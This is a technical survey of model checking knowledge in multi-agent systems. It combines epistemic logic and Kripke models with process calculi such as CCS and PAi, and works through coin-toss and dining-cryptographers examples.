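# Model Checking Knowledge in Multi-Agent Systems with Epistemic Logic and Process Calculi

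## Models of knowledge and models of concurrent processes

Epistemic logic is the study of statements about what someone knows. Philosophers including Georg Henrik von Wright and Jaakko Hintikka founded it in the 1950s and early 1960s, and computer scientists later used it to reason about machines that can detect only part of a network's activity. A process calculus is a small formal language for describing programs, devices or people that act at the same time and exchange messages. Many later process calculi are based on Robin Milner's Calculus of Communicating Systems (CCS), which dates from 1980.

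Protocols for exchanging keys or paying anonymously need to be described both as concurrent processes and in terms of what each participant knows. Their designers have to get the order of the messages right and make sure that by the end Alice knows that Bob has the key while an eavesdropper does not. Model checking, in which an algorithm decides whether a model satisfies a formula, can verify such requirements automatically, provided that one model covers both the messages and the knowledge.

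### Knowledge as what an agent cannot rule out

Ann tosses a coin, looks at it and covers it with her hand. Bob watches her do this but does not see how the coin landed. There are two possible worlds, or complete ways things might be: h, where the coin shows heads, and t, where it shows tails. Ann can tell them apart, but Bob cannot.

A Kripke model, named after the logician Saul Kripke, records this. It consists of a set of worlds W, a relation R_i on W for each agent i, and a valuation V, which specifies the basic facts that hold in each world. An agent is anything that can have knowledge, such as a person, a program or a server. The relation R_i links a world w to every world that i cannot rule out when w is the actual one. It is called the indistinguishability or accessibility relation. In the coin model, R_Ann contains only the pairs (h,h) and (t,t), while R_Bob contains all four pairs.

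The formula K_i φ, read "agent i knows that φ", then has a simple truth condition, which van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues (2015), in *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, trace back to Hintikka:

M, w ⊨ K_i φ if and only if M, v ⊨ φ for every world v with w R_i v.

The sign ⊨ means that the formula on its right is true at the world on its left. Suppose the coin shows heads. Ann's relation leads from h only to h, so K_Ann heads is true at h. Bob's relation leads from h to both h and t, and heads is false at t, so K_Bob heads is false at h.

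Formulas about knowledge of knowledge need no additional definitions and can be evaluated from the inside out. For example, "Bob knows that Ann knows how the coin fell" is written K_Bob (K_Ann heads ∨ K_Ann ¬heads). At h, the disjunction is true because K_Ann heads holds. At t, Ann's relation leads only to t, where heads is false, so K_Ann ¬heads holds and the disjunction is true again. Bob's relation leads from h only to h and t, so the whole formula is true at h. Bob therefore knows that Ann knows how the coin fell, although he does not know this himself.

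That result assumes that Bob saw Ann look. If he is unsure whether she did, the model needs two more worlds, h′ and t′, in which the coin lies as in h and t but Ann has not looked. She cannot tell h′ from t′, and Bob cannot tell any of the four worlds apart. At h′ Ann does not know how the coin lies, so the nested formula now fails at h. Two worlds can therefore share all their basic facts and differ only in what somebody knows, as h and h′ do. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues reach the same conclusion from an example in which a voicemail may or may not have been passed on in time.

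### The principles of S5

The standard logic of knowledge, S5, also requires each agent's relation to be an equivalence relation, which sorts the worlds into groups whose members the agent cannot tell apart. Each principle of the logic corresponds to a property of the relation.

| Principle | Formula | What it demands of R_i |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | K_i(φ → ψ) → (K_i φ → K_i ψ) | nothing; it holds in every Kripke model |
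| Truth | K_i φ → φ | reflexive: every world is linked to itself |
| Positive introspection | K_i φ → K_i K_i φ | transitive: if w leads to u and u to v, then w leads to v |
| Negative introspection | ¬K_i φ → K_i ¬K_i φ | Euclidean: if w leads to u and to v, then u leads to v |

Each principle can fail when the property it needs is missing. If a world w is not linked to itself, φ can be false at w but true in every world that w leads to, so the agent "knows" a falsehood at w. Negative introspection can fail if w leads to u and v but u does not lead to v. Suppose φ is false only at v. Then the agent does not know φ at w, but K_i φ holds at u. Since w leads to u, the agent at w does not know that it does not know φ.

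Girlando and Montesi (2026), in *Library-Grade Modal Logic*, give two equivalent axiomatizations of S5. The first adds the truth principle and both introspection principles to the basic logic. The second replaces negative introspection with φ → K_i ¬K_i ¬φ (if φ is true, agent i knows that it does not know φ to be false), which requires the accessibility relation to be symmetric.

Another rule is that if φ is valid, meaning true in every world of every model, then so is K_i φ. Together with distribution, this rule makes every agent a perfect reasoner who knows all logical truths and all consequences of what it knows, which no real agent does. *Dynamic epistemic logic* (van Eijck and van Ditmarsch, 2008) lists the question "Realistic assumptions for knowledge?" beside the truth and introspection principles and leaves it open. The idealisation is awkward for protocols because an agent that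 sees a large number knows its prime factors, since they are the same in every possible world, and much of cryptography depends on nobody being able to find them.

### What a group knows

"Everyone in the group G knows φ", written E_G φ, is the conjunction of the statements K_i φ for the members i of G. In the model, it corresponds to the union of the members' relations, so φ must hold in every world that at least one member cannot rule out.

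Distributed knowledge, D_G φ, is what the members of G would know if they pooled their information. It uses the intersection of their relations, because a world remains possible after pooling only if no member can rule it out. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues illustrate it with two mothers, Alice and Betty, whose daughters may each be at the playground or at the library. Each girl has promised to phone her mother if she is at the playground without the other, and neither has phoned. Alice can therefore rule out that her own daughter is alone at the playground, which leaves three cases: both girls are at the playground, both are at the library, or only Betty's daughter is at the playground. Betty is also left with three cases, the same first two and the one in which only Alice's daughter is at the playground. Let q be "the girls are in the same place". Neither mother knows q, since each still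 has a case in which the girls are apart. But only the first two cases are possible for both mothers, and q is true in each, so the mothers have distributed knowledge of q.

Common knowledge, C_G φ, is stronger than "everyone knows" because it requires that everyone in G knows φ, that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The transitive closure of the union of the members' relations captures all these conditions. It links w to v whenever a chain of steps leads from w to v, each along some member's relation, and C_G φ holds at w if φ holds in every world to which w is linked. In the first coin model, where Bob saw Ann look, it is common knowledge between them that Ann knows how the coin fell.

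Communication often fails to produce common knowledge. In another example from the same chapter, a sender's messages reach a receiver either at once or one second late. Suppose a message is sent at time 0 and arrives at time 0. The receiver cannot rule out that it was sent at −1 and arrived late. If it had been sent at −1, the sender could not have ruled out that it arrived at −1, and if it had arrived at −1, the receiver could not have ruled out that it was sent at −2. The same reasoning repeats without end, so even if both know that the delay is at most one second, there is no number m for which it is common knowledge that the message was sent no earlier than m seconds before time 0.

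For any member i of the group G, C_G φ implies E_G φ, which implies K_i φ, which implies D_G φ. None of the converse implications holds in general.

### Processes and their transition systems

A Kripke model of knowledge is a still picture. Process calculi deal with what happens next. The fragment of CCS needed here starts from 0, the process that does nothing, and builds larger processes with three operators:

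- Prefix: α.P performs the action α and then behaves as P.
- Choice: P + Q behaves as P or as Q, and the first action settles which.
- Parallel composition: P | Q runs both side by side.

An action c receives on the channel c, and its complement c̄ sends on it. Processes can be combined in two ways, by choice or by parallel composition. *Logic Column 12*, a tutorial on logical verification, stresses that only one part of a choice proceeds, whereas all parts of a parallel composition do.

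The exact meaning of a term comes from rules that derive its possible steps from those of its parts. The notation P —α→ P′ means that P can perform α and become P′.

1. α.P —α→ P.
2. If P —α→ P′, then P + Q —α→ P′, and likewise for steps of Q.
3. If P —α→ P′, then P | Q —α→ P′ | Q, and likewise for steps of Q.
4. If P —c̄→ P′ and Q —c→ Q′, then P | Q —τ→ P′ | Q′, and the same with the roles exchanged.

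Rule 4 synchronises a send and a receive, so both processes move in one step. The result is the action τ, which an outsider cannot identify.

Let Ann be the process c̄.0, which sends once, and Bob the process c.d.0, which receives and then performs d (say, pays out a bet). Applying the rules to c̄.0 | c.d.0 until nothing new turns up gives six states:

- s0 is c̄.0 | c.d.0. It goes by c̄ to s1, by c to s2 and by τ to s3.
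- s1 is 0 | c.d.0. It goes by c to s3.
- s2 is c̄.0 | d.0. It goes by c̄ to s3 and by d to s4.
- s3 is 0 | d.0. It goes by d to s5.
- s4 is c̄.0 | 0. It goes by c̄ to s5.
- s5 is 0 | 0, where nothing more can happen.

This graph is the labelled transition system (LTS) of the term. Formally, an LTS consists of a set of states, a set of action labels and a set of triples (s, α, s′), one for each arrow. It resembles a finite automaton, but as *A Logical Way to Negotiate Services* (2023) points out, it can have infinitely many states and has no designated end states.

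The graph includes the arrows labelled c or c̄ because Ann might send to somebody else, or Bob might receive from somebody else, if the term became part of a larger system. The restriction operator prevents outsiders from using channel c. Ann and Bob can then use c only to synchronise with each other, which reduces the graph to s0 —τ→ s3 —d→ s5.

### Logics of action, and when two processes count as the same

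Hennessy-Milner logic (HML) expresses properties of an LTS, just as epistemic logic expresses properties of a model of knowledge. It has true, false, "and", "or" and two operators for each action. *Hennessy-Milner Logic in CSLib, the Lean Computer Science Library* (Montesi, Peressotti and Rademaker, 2026) defines these operators as follows. The formula ⟨α⟩φ holds at s if some α-arrow leads from s to a state where φ holds. The formula [α]φ holds at s if every α-arrow from s leads to a state where φ holds, so it holds trivially if no α-arrow leaves s. At s0, ⟨τ⟩⟨d⟩true holds because Ann and Bob can communicate, after which Bob can pay. The formula [d]false also holds at s0, which means that d is impossible in that state.

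An HML formula reaches only as many steps ahead as it has nested operators, so no single formula can express "always" or "eventually" for systems of every size. The modal mu-calculus, which Dexter Kozen introduced in 1983, removes this limit by adding fixed points. Let ⟨−⟩ mean "by some action". The formula μX.(⟨d⟩true ∨ ⟨−⟩X) picks out the smallest set X that contains every state where d is possible and every state with an arrow into X. On a finite LTS, one can compute this set by starting from the empty set and adding states in rounds. For the six-state system, the first round adds s2 and s3, where Bob can pay at once. The second adds s0 and s1, which have arrows into that set. The third adds nothing, so the computation stops, leaving out s4 and s5, where Bob has already paid. The formula means "d can eventually happen". Its counterpart νX.(φ ∧ [−]X) picks out the largest set X of states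 where φ holds and every arrow leads back into X. One computes it by starting from all the states and removing those that fail this condition, and it means "φ holds now and always will". The mu-calculus can express everything that HML and the usual temporal logics of computer science, such as CTL*, can express (Aldini and Fusco, 2026, *Bridging concurrency theory and epistemic models*).

A bisimulation is a relation between states such that, whenever it links s to t, every step s —α→ s′ has a matching step t —α→ t′ with s′ linked to t′, and every step of t has a matching step of s in the same way. Two states are bisimilar, and so behave alike, if some bisimulation links them. Bisimilarity can distinguish states that allow the same sequences of actions. For example, c.(d.0 + e.0) and c.d.0 + c.e.0 both allow c followed by d, and c followed by e. After c, however, the first process can do either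 d or e, while the second can do only one of them, so the two are not bisimilar. The formula ⟨c⟩(⟨d⟩true ∧ ⟨e⟩true) shows this difference, since it is true of the first process and false of the second.

The Hennessy-Milner theorem states that if every state has only finitely many α-successors for each action α, then two states are bisimilar exactly when they satisfy the same HML formulas. Induction on formulas shows that bisimilar states satisfy the same formulas. For the converse, suppose that s and t satisfy the same formulas and that s has an α-step to s′, but that none of the n α-successors of t satisfies the same formulas as s′. Then for each of these successors, there is a formula that is true at s′ and false at that successor. The conjunction of these formulas, prefixed with ⟨α⟩, is true at s and false at t, which is a contradiction. The conjunction is finite because t has only finitely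 many α-successors. Montesi and colleagues carried out the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and their proof applies directly to CCS.

Bisimulation also applies to Kripke models, with agents' relations in place of actions and the extra condition that worlds linked by the bisimulation agree on the basic facts. Bisimilar worlds satisfy the same formulas built from K_i and C_G, but they can differ on distributed knowledge, D_G. Suppose neither Ann nor Bob has seen how a coin fell, so both agents' relations link the heads world h and the tails world t. A second model has four worlds in a ring, alternating between heads and tails. Ann confuses neighbours across the first and third links, and Bob across the second and fourth. In every world of both models, each agent considers one heads world and one tails world possible, so all the heads worlds are bisimilar. But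 in the ring, the only world both agents consider possible is the actual one, so Ann and Bob jointly know how the coin fell, which they do not in the two-world model. Merging bisimilar worlds to save space therefore preserves the truth of formulas built from K_i and C_G but can change the truth of formulas containing D_G.

### Model checking, and the case for a combined model

Aldini and Fusco prove a one-to-one correspondence between LTSs and Kripke frames (Kripke models without the valuation), in which each action plays the role of an "agent" and its arrows form that agent's relation. Girlando and Montesi use this similarity to derive HML in Lean from a general theory of modal logic, which cut the code specific to HML by 67%. However, an arrow in an LTS represents an event that moves the system to another state, whereas an arrow in a model of knowledge means that an agent in one state cannot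 rule out another.

Model checking applies to both kinds of model. *Model Checking Temporal Epistemic Logic* (Lomuscio and Penczek, 2015) represents a system S as a logical model M_S and its specification P as a formula φ_P, and an algorithm decides whether M_S ⊨ φ_P. The evaluations above, of Bob's knowledge about Ann and of "d can eventually happen", were model checking by hand. Model checking tests whether a formula holds in one given model, not whether it is valid in all models, which is a matter for theorem proving. It is done before the system runs and covers everything the system could do, whereas runtime verification, the subject of *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), checks single executions as they happen. The obstacle is the number of states, which can reach 2ⁿ for a program with n on/off variables. This growth is called state explosion.

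Neither formalism alone can express a protocol's full specification. In the closed system s0 —τ→ s3 —d→ s5, HML can express that Bob is able to pay after the communication, but it has no operator for saying that Bob knows at s3 how the coin fell. A designer could add an action "Bob learns heads" and check that it occurs, but would then be deciding by hand when Bob learns something, which is what needs to be verified. *Operational and Epistemic Approaches to Protocol Analysis* (Dechesne, Mousavi and Orzan, 2007) describes the choice as one between such ad hoc correctness criteria and complicated epistemic models of the protocol's behaviour.

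A standard test case shows the gap between the two kinds of model. Three cryptographers have dined, and either one of them or the US National Security Agency has paid. They follow a protocol of coin tosses and announcements. If one of them paid, the other two should then know that somebody at the table did, but not who. For a cryptographer i who did not pay, with companions j and k, the requirement is K_i(paid_j ∨ paid_k) ∧ ¬K_i paid_j ∧ ¬K_i paid_k. One cannot verify this by inspecting a single run, because it depends on which other runs would have looked the same to i. Wang (2010) argues in *Epistemic Modelling and Protocol Dynamics* that ordinary temporal logic cannot express some security properties faithfully without knowledge operators, but that these operators increase the computation needed for model checking.

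Starting from the epistemic side has its own difficulty, because the modeller has to construct the model from an informal story. According to van Eijck and van Ditmarsch, this means working out the relevant facts, the agents, the worlds and a relation for each agent. For every event, the modeller must also work out what might have happened, the conditions under which each possibility could occur, and another relation for each agent. This is quick for one coin but harder for their card puzzle, in which two players each hold three cards from a pack of seven and try to tell each other their hands in front of an eavesdropper who holds the last card. The initial model for this puzzle has 140 worlds, and one wrong link can change who knows what. Wang cites the remark that no algorithm produces the initial model, and suggests process algebra could help because its rules generate a model from the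 parts of a term, as they did for Ann and Bob.

A process term and its rules can supply the states and steps of a model, but they do not determine the agents' epistemic relations. Methods for combining processes with knowledge differ mainly in where they get these relations. *An Epistemic Logic for Labelled Transition Systems* (Knight, Mardare and Panangaden, 2011) derives them from the part of a run that an agent has observed. *Reconciling operational and epistemic approaches to the formal analysis of crypto-based security* (Mahrooghi and Mousavi) derives them from the messages an agent has the keys to decrypt. Other methods use a model of knowledge that each event updates, or each agent's own store of information.

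## Knowledge inferred from a partly observed run

In the process algebra with identities (PAi) of Dechesne and colleagues, the modeller writes beside each action in the process term which agents see it. The rules of the language then determine which states each agent cannot tell apart, so the modeller does not have to define these relations by hand.

### Actions with an audience

PAi resembles CCS. It has choice P + Q and parallel composition P || Q, but replaces the prefix α.P with full sequencing P ; Q. Its basic step is a decorated action (J)a, where a is an action and J is the set of agents who see it. Agents outside J see ρ(a) instead. The renaming function ρ, which the modeller defines once for the whole protocol, gives every action a "public appearance".

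Suppose a stands for "Alice answers yes to Bob", and J contains Alice and Bob. If ρ(a) = a, everybody in the room hears the answer. If ρ(a) = whisper, and a "no" would also appear as whisper, the others can tell that Alice has answered but not what she said. If ρ(a) = τ, they notice nothing.

A send !a with audience J and a receive ?a with audience J′ combine into the single action a with audience J ∪ J′. In CCS the result would be τ, but PAi keeps the name a because what third parties learn can depend on it. A send or receive without a matching partner does not take place.

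An agent in PAi is only a name that can occur in audiences. Dechesne and Mousavi (2013), in *Interpreted systems semantics for process algebra with identity annotations*, restate the language under the name CCSi and stress that agents and processes need not correspond one to one. An agent may take part in several processes, and a process may involve several agents. An eavesdropper can therefore have knowledge without performing any action.

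### When two histories look the same

A state in PAi is a pair (p, π), where the process p is what remains to be done and the history π is the list of decorated actions so far. The history is needed because ordinary CCS keeps only p. Both branches of a ; p + b ; p would then lead to the same state, which would not record whether a or b had happened.

Write π ~_i π′ when the histories π and π′ look the same to agent i. Every history looks the same as itself. If π ~_i π′ already holds, it continues to hold in these cases:

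- Both histories grow by the same action a, and i is in both audiences.
- They grow by a and b, i is in neither audience, and ρ(a) = ρ(b).
- They grow by a, which i sees, and by b, which i does not see but which has the public appearance a.
- Only one of them grows, by an action that i does not notice (τ itself, or an action outside i's view with public appearance τ).

Under these rules, agent i cannot distinguish two histories if and only if they give the same sequence after each action is replaced by what i sees of it and every τ is removed. Since this test is an equality between sequences, ~_i is an equivalence relation, as S5 requires. The case of mixed audiences allows for decoys, where an outsider who sees a cannot rule out that the action was actually b.

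The result is an annotated labelled transition system (ALTS). It has the states (p, π), the usual transitions with the audiences removed from their labels, a marker for states where the process may end, and an initial state with an empty history. For each agent i, a relation links two states whenever their histories look the same to i, whatever processes remain to run.

The coin with which Ann and Bob began shows how much a short term can generate. Let h and t be the two ways the coin can land, with ρ(h) = ρ(t) = toss, and take the process

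(Ann)h + (Ann)t + (∅)h + (∅)t,

in which ∅ is the empty audience. Bob sees "toss" in all four cases. Ann sees h in one, t in another, and only "toss" in the remaining two. After the toss, Bob therefore confuses all four states, and Ann confuses just the two in which she did not look. That is the four-world model in which Bob is unsure whether Ann looked.

### A choice that gives itself away

Dechesne and colleagues illustrate the method with two agents and the process

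(1)a ; (1,2)d + (1)b + (1)c,

where a, b and c all have the public appearance "dum". Agent 1 makes a choice. Agent 2 notices that a choice has taken place but not which one.

| Actions so far | What agent 1 has seen | What agent 2 has seen |
|---|---|---|
| none | nothing | nothing |
| a | a | dum |
| b | b | dum |
| c | c | dum |
| a, then d | a, d | dum, d |

Agent 1's sequences all differ, so she always knows the state. Agent 2 has the same sequence whether the first step is a, b or c. After a, she knows that one of the three has happened, but not which. If d follows, her sequence becomes "dum, d", which occurs in only one row. She then infers that the first step was a, without having been shown or told this.

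The inference depends on the word "reachable" in the definition of knowledge, by which K_i φ is true at a state if φ holds at every *reachable* state that i cannot distinguish from it. A history of b followed by d would also look like "dum, d" to agent 2, but no run of this process produces it. If (1)b were replaced by (1)b ; (1,2)d, such a run would exist, and after d agent 2 would know only that the first step was a or b. The agents thus know which runs the protocol allows. Since every agent's knowledge, at every level of nesting, is evaluated over the same reachable states, the protocol is in effect common knowledge.

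If a, b and c had the public appearance τ instead, agent 2 could not tell even the initial state from the three that follow it, but could still infer a from d. When no action appears as τ, each step adds one item to every agent's sequence, so every agent can count the steps. Dechesne and Mousavi point out this property, called synchronicity, in their model of the dining cryptographers. They also turn each agent's sequence into its local state in an interpreted system, and prove that the local states at the end of a run match what the agents perceive of the corresponding history.

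### The epistemic mu-calculus with past

To state such properties, Dechesne and colleagues define a logic they call Eµ. It contains the modal mu-calculus, the knowledge operators K_i and operators for the past. The formula ⟨←a⟩φ holds at s if some arrow labelled a leads into s from a state where φ holds. Dropping the label, ⟨←⟩φ allows any action. A fixed point then expresses that a has happened at some time:

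done(a) = μX.(⟨←a⟩true ∨ ⟨←⟩X).

Three formulas summarise the example, and all are true at its initial state:

- ⟨a⟩(K_1 done(a) ∧ ¬K_2 done(a))
- ⟨a⟩K_2(done(a) ∨ done(b) ∨ done(c))
- ⟨a⟩⟨d⟩K_2 done(a)

Common knowledge needs no operator of its own, since C_J φ can be defined as νX.⋀_{i∈J} K_i(X ∧ φ). This formula denotes the largest set X of states such that, from each state in X, every state that a member of J considers possible satisfies φ and is also in X. Therefore φ holds at every state reachable in one or more steps along the members' relations, as common knowledge requires.

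The paper's abbreviation for "every path eventually reaches φ", μX.(φ ∨ [−]X), needs a correction because a state with no next step satisfies [−]X trivially. On a finite tree, the leaves therefore satisfy the formula, then the states just above them, and so on up to the root, whatever φ is. Replacing [−]X with ⟨−⟩true ∧ [−]X fixes this. The paper uses the faulty version to check that the cryptographers eventually reach the right conclusion, so those checks would succeed even if they never reached it. The anonymity formula does not depend on this abbreviation.

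Two theorems relate Eµ to the two logics it combines. Removing the agents' relations from an ALTS leaves an ordinary LTS, in which every formula without knowledge operators is true at the same states as before. Removing the arrows instead leaves a Kripke model whose worlds are the reachable states and whose basic facts have the form "a has happened". A formula of epistemic logic with common knowledge is true at a state of this model exactly when its translation into Eµ, which replaces each basic fact with done(a), is true at that state in the ALTS. Eµ is therefore a conservative extension of both logics.

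The proofs are simple because Eµ keeps the truth conditions of the two logics it combines almost unchanged. In practice, a designer can check the order of the messages first and add questions about knowledge later without redoing the work. On the epistemic side, the only basic facts are past actions, so anything else that matters, such as who paid for dinner, has to be modelled as a past action.

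### The dining cryptographers

The three cryptographers protocol, which David Chaum published in 1988, concerns who paid. Each neighbouring pair tosses a coin that only those two can see. Each cryptographer then announces 1 if the two coins they can see differ and 0 if they agree, except that a cryptographer who paid announces the opposite.

Each coin has the value 0 or 1, paying counts as 1 and not paying as 0, and ⊕ is exclusive or, which gives 1 when its two arguments differ. Cryptographer 1 announces paid_1 ⊕ c12 ⊕ c31, where c12 is the coin shared with cryptographer 2 and c31 the one shared with cryptographer 3. The other two announcements have the same form. In the exclusive or of all three announcements, each coin occurs twice and cancels out, so the result is 1 if one of the three cryptographers paid and 0 if the National Security Agency did.

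Let the coins 1-2, 2-3 and 3-1 show 1, 0 and 1, and let cryptographer 2 be the payer. The announcements are:

- Cryptographer 1: 0 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 1 = 0
- Cryptographer 2: 1 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 0 = 0
- Cryptographer 3: 0 ⊕ 0 ⊕ 1 = 1

The exclusive or of the announcements 0, 0, 1 is 1, so someone at the table paid. Four possible payers and eight coin outcomes give 32 cases, six of which produce these announcements.

| Payer | Coin 1-2 | Coin 2-3 | Coin 3-1 | Which cryptographers still consider this case possible |
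|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (the actual case) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | none |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | none |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

Cryptographer 1 did not pay and has seen coins 1-2 and 3-1, both showing 1. Two cases are consistent with these observations. Either cryptographer 2 paid and the hidden coin shows 0, or cryptographer 3 paid and the hidden coin shows 1. So K_1(paid_2 ∨ paid_3) is true, while K_1 paid_2 and K_1 paid_3 are both false. Cryptographer 3 likewise knows that 1 or 2 paid, but not which. An outsider who hears only the announcements cannot exclude any of the six cases.

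The argument does not depend on these numbers. Coin 2-3 affects only the announcements of cryptographers 2 and 3. Reversing its outcome changes both announcements, and making 3 the payer instead of 2 changes both back. So for every run in which 2 paid, there is another in which 3 paid and cryptographer 1 observes exactly the same things.

In PAi, a process called Master first tells each cryptographer whether to pay. Each cryptographer then flips a coin, passes the result to the neighbour on one side, receives a result from the neighbour on the other, makes an announcement, and draws a conclusion. The renaming function hides the contents of the private steps. When cryptographer 2 learns that she is to pay, the action is pay(2,yes), but the other two see only pay(2), just as they would if the action were pay(2,no). Everyone sees the announcements unchanged.

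Let ◇ψ abbreviate μX.(ψ ∨ ⟨−⟩X), "ψ can come to hold". The anonymity of cryptographer i is then

[pay(i,yes)] ⋀_{j≠i} ¬◇K_j done(pay(i,yes)).

The formula means that once i has agreed to pay, no continuation of the protocol leads to a state where another cryptographer j knows it. Dechesne and colleagues evaluate it at the initial state. However, Master always deals with cryptographer 1 first, so pay(2,yes) and pay(3,yes) are impossible there, and the formula is vacuously true for i = 2 and i = 3. A version that tests all three cryptographers requires the formula to hold in every reachable state, which is written νX.(φ ∧ [−]X), where φ is the formula above. The protocol also satisfies this stronger version, by the coin-turning argument.

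An agent in an ALTS never forgets. If j knows at some point that a has happened, j still knows it at every later point, because any history that looks the same to j at the later point also looked the same to j at the earlier one. Checking the ends of the runs is therefore enough.

Eµ has no operator for distributed knowledge, so it cannot directly express what two colluding diners would know together. Cryptographers 1 and 3 have only the actual case in common in the table, so they would identify 2 as the payer by comparing notes. A modeller can still express their combined knowledge by adding a fourth agent to every audience that contains 1 or 3, since an agent need not be a process.

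Dechesne and Mousavi give a smaller version with two cryptographers and an outside observer. The two diners can always work out which of them paid, so the payer must be hidden only from the observer. The announcements are 1 and 0 if diner 1 paid and the two coins agree, or if diner 2 paid and the coins differ. Even this version has too many states to examine by hand, and they checked it with a prototype program.

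Process algebraists had already verified the protocol without knowledge operators, by showing that certain processes are equivalent. According to Dechesne and colleagues, that approach needs a new description for each property and each observer, whereas a single ALTS contains every observer's point of view.

### Partial sight of states instead of actions

In PAi, agents see actions imperfectly and do not see states at all. *Combining Epistemic Logic and Hennessy-Milner Logic* (Knight et al., 2012) instead makes every action visible to all agents. It starts from any LTS and lets the modeller give each agent an equivalence relation on the states.

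An example from the paper shows that relations on states alone are too crude to define what an agent knows. Agent i cannot tell s0 from s1, or s2 from s3, and the only transition is s0 —a→ s2. Suppose the system starts in s0 and i observes a. Since a is impossible in s1, i can infer that the system was in s0 and is now in s2. But the given relation still links s2 to s3, so a definition of knowledge based on it alone would imply that i cannot rule out s3.

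Knight and colleagues therefore extend the indistinguishability relations from states to histories, which are sequences of states and actions. Two histories are indistinguishable to agent i if they contain the same actions in the same order and their corresponding states are indistinguishable to i. In the example, only one history has a single a as its actions, so i knows the current state after a. Agent i also knows then that the system was in s0, written K_i⟨←⟩(at s0), but i did not know this while the system was in s0, so ⟨←⟩K_i(at s0) is false.

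A longer example has three agents i, j and l, a diamond and a bag. Each agent can reach into the bag and take the diamond if it is there, drop the diamond into the bag, or pretend to drop it. Agents see all these gestures but know only whether they hold the diamond themselves. Suppose j has it. Agent l considers three places possible: the bag, i's hands and j's hands. After i makes a dropping gesture, i's hands must be empty, which leaves the bag and j's hands. After j makes the same gesture, l knows that the diamond is in the bag without having seen the diamond. Agent i does not know this yet, because l might have been holding the diamond all along.

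Their logic has operators for one step forward or back by a given action, for any number of steps in either direction, and for knowledge. It comes with a set of axioms. Some describe time, such as the uniqueness of the past, and others are those of S5. A single axiom connects the two parts:

⟨←a⟩K_i φ → K_i⟨←a⟩φ.

If agent i knew φ before the last step, a, then i now knows that φ held before that step. This axiom expresses perfect recall. The converse fails in the four-state example, where i learns which state the system was in only after the system has left it.

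Knight and colleagues state that these axioms are complete for the unfoldings of labelled transition systems, meaning that every formula true in all such models is provable. They claim this only for single formulas, because completeness cannot hold for infinite sets of premises in this logic. For example, no model satisfies the infinite set "p now", "p after any one step", "p after any two steps" and so on, together with "p does not always hold". But every finite part of this set has a model, and a proof can use only finitely many premises, so no proof can derive a contradiction from the set.

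However, the argument in their 2011 version has a gap. It constructs a finite model without cycles for any formula that the axioms do not refute. The formula "from now on there is always a next step" is true in an infinite run, so sound axioms cannot refute it, but it has no finite model of this kind, because a finite tree has leaves, which have no next step. They also use this construction to claim that an algorithm can decide whether a formula has a model. Both the theorem and this claim may well be true, but each needs a new proof.

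The two approaches overlap more than their definitions suggest. One can reproduce the choice between a, b and c by giving all three arrows the label "dum" and letting them lead to different states, which agent 1 can tell apart and agent 2 cannot. This method cannot reproduce an action that an agent fails to notice, because histories of different lengths always count as distinguishable. PAi also has common knowledge, which Knight and colleagues' logic cannot express. In the diamond example, it cannot state that the diamond's location is common knowledge. However, their framework applies to any transition system, whichever process calculus it comes from.

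### Equations between epistemic processes

Process algebraists often prove two terms equal by calculation, as in ordinary algebra, without generating any states. Mahrooghi and Jalili (2013), in *An Algebraic Theory of Epistemic Processes*, set out to make this possible when agents have knowledge. They work with CryptoPAi, in which actions carry encrypted data. PAi is the special case without data.

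Mahrooghi and Jalili first had to decide when two processes count as equal. Ordinary bisimilarity ignores the agents, so they also require that matching steps leave every agent with histories that look the same to it. Whether two processes are equal then depends on the histories from which the comparison starts. For example, a process that sends 0 encrypted under a key and one that sends 1 under the same key look alike to an agent without the key, until another part of the system reveals the key. They therefore define three versions of equality. One compares the processes after a fixed history, another after any history, and the strictest allows the surroundings to change the history again at every step. Only the strictest still holds when equal processes run in parallel with others, so it is the one that makes it safe to calculate with parts of a system.

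Their axioms include familiar laws such as P + P = P and P + Q = Q + P. One of the new laws concerns audiences: if ρ(a) = a, then (I)a ; P = (J)a ; P for any I and J, because outsiders see the same thing as insiders. Other axioms replace parallel composition by choice and sequence. For a message m that agent 1 sends to agent 2, they give

(1)!m || (2)?m = (1)!m ; (2)?m + (2)?m ; (1)!m + (1,2)m.

An operator that blocks unmatched sends and receives turns the first two summands into 0, which leaves just (1,2)m, a message that both agents see.

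Mahrooghi and Jalili state that the axioms are sound, so that provably equal processes are bisimilar in the strictest sense, and complete for terms without variables, so that bisimilar processes are provably equal. However, the printed list is incomplete. Let a and b be different actions with empty audiences and the same public appearance. Then (∅)a and (∅)b look alike to everyone and are bisimilar, but no axiom allows one action name to replace another. Adding the equation d ; P = d′ ; P for any decorated actions d and d′ that look alike to every agent would fill this gap, and a step in their proofs shows that the equation is sound. A more serious fault is that one axiom allows 0 to replace 1 inside an encrypted message, although an agent who already holds the key can tell the difference, as an example in the same paper shows.

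In 2007, Dechesne and colleagues asked which notion of bisimulation corresponds to Eµ, and expected that it would have to match steps backwards as well as forwards. Mahrooghi and Jalili give an answer for a smaller logic, HML with K_i added. In this logic, ⟨a⟩φ means that some action that looks like a to every agent leads to a state where φ holds. They argue that two processes satisfy the same formulas of this logic exactly when they are bisimilar in the strictest sense. The question remains open for Eµ, which can distinguish (∅)a from (∅)b because its ⟨a⟩ refers to the real action.

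### Fixed audiences and growing trees

The modeller fixes the audience of each action when writing the term. Different branches can have different audiences, as in the coin example, but a past action never becomes more visible to an agent later. This is wrong for encrypted messages, because an agent who has stored two of them and later receives the key can look back "with a fresh eye", as Wang puts it, and tell them apart. In PAi, receiving the key adds the same visible action to both histories, so histories that looked alike before still look alike. Dechesne and colleagues therefore recommend PAi for protocols that run over channels already known to be secure, such as voting, auctions and fair exchange, where the danger comes from the participants. Mahrooghi and Mousavi introduced CryptoPAi, which removes this restriction by making the relations depend on the keys that agents have received.

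Keeping histories also makes models large. Ten processes that run in parallel and perform one action each have 1,024 states in CCS, one for every set of actions already performed. In PAi the order also matters, so there are 9,864,101 histories. Since histories never merge, the state space is always a tree. PAi has no operator for repetition, so with finitely many choices the tree is finite and the truth conditions of Eµ can serve directly as a model checking algorithm. However, PAi cannot model a server that answers requests forever. Perfect recall requires extra computation in other formalisms too.

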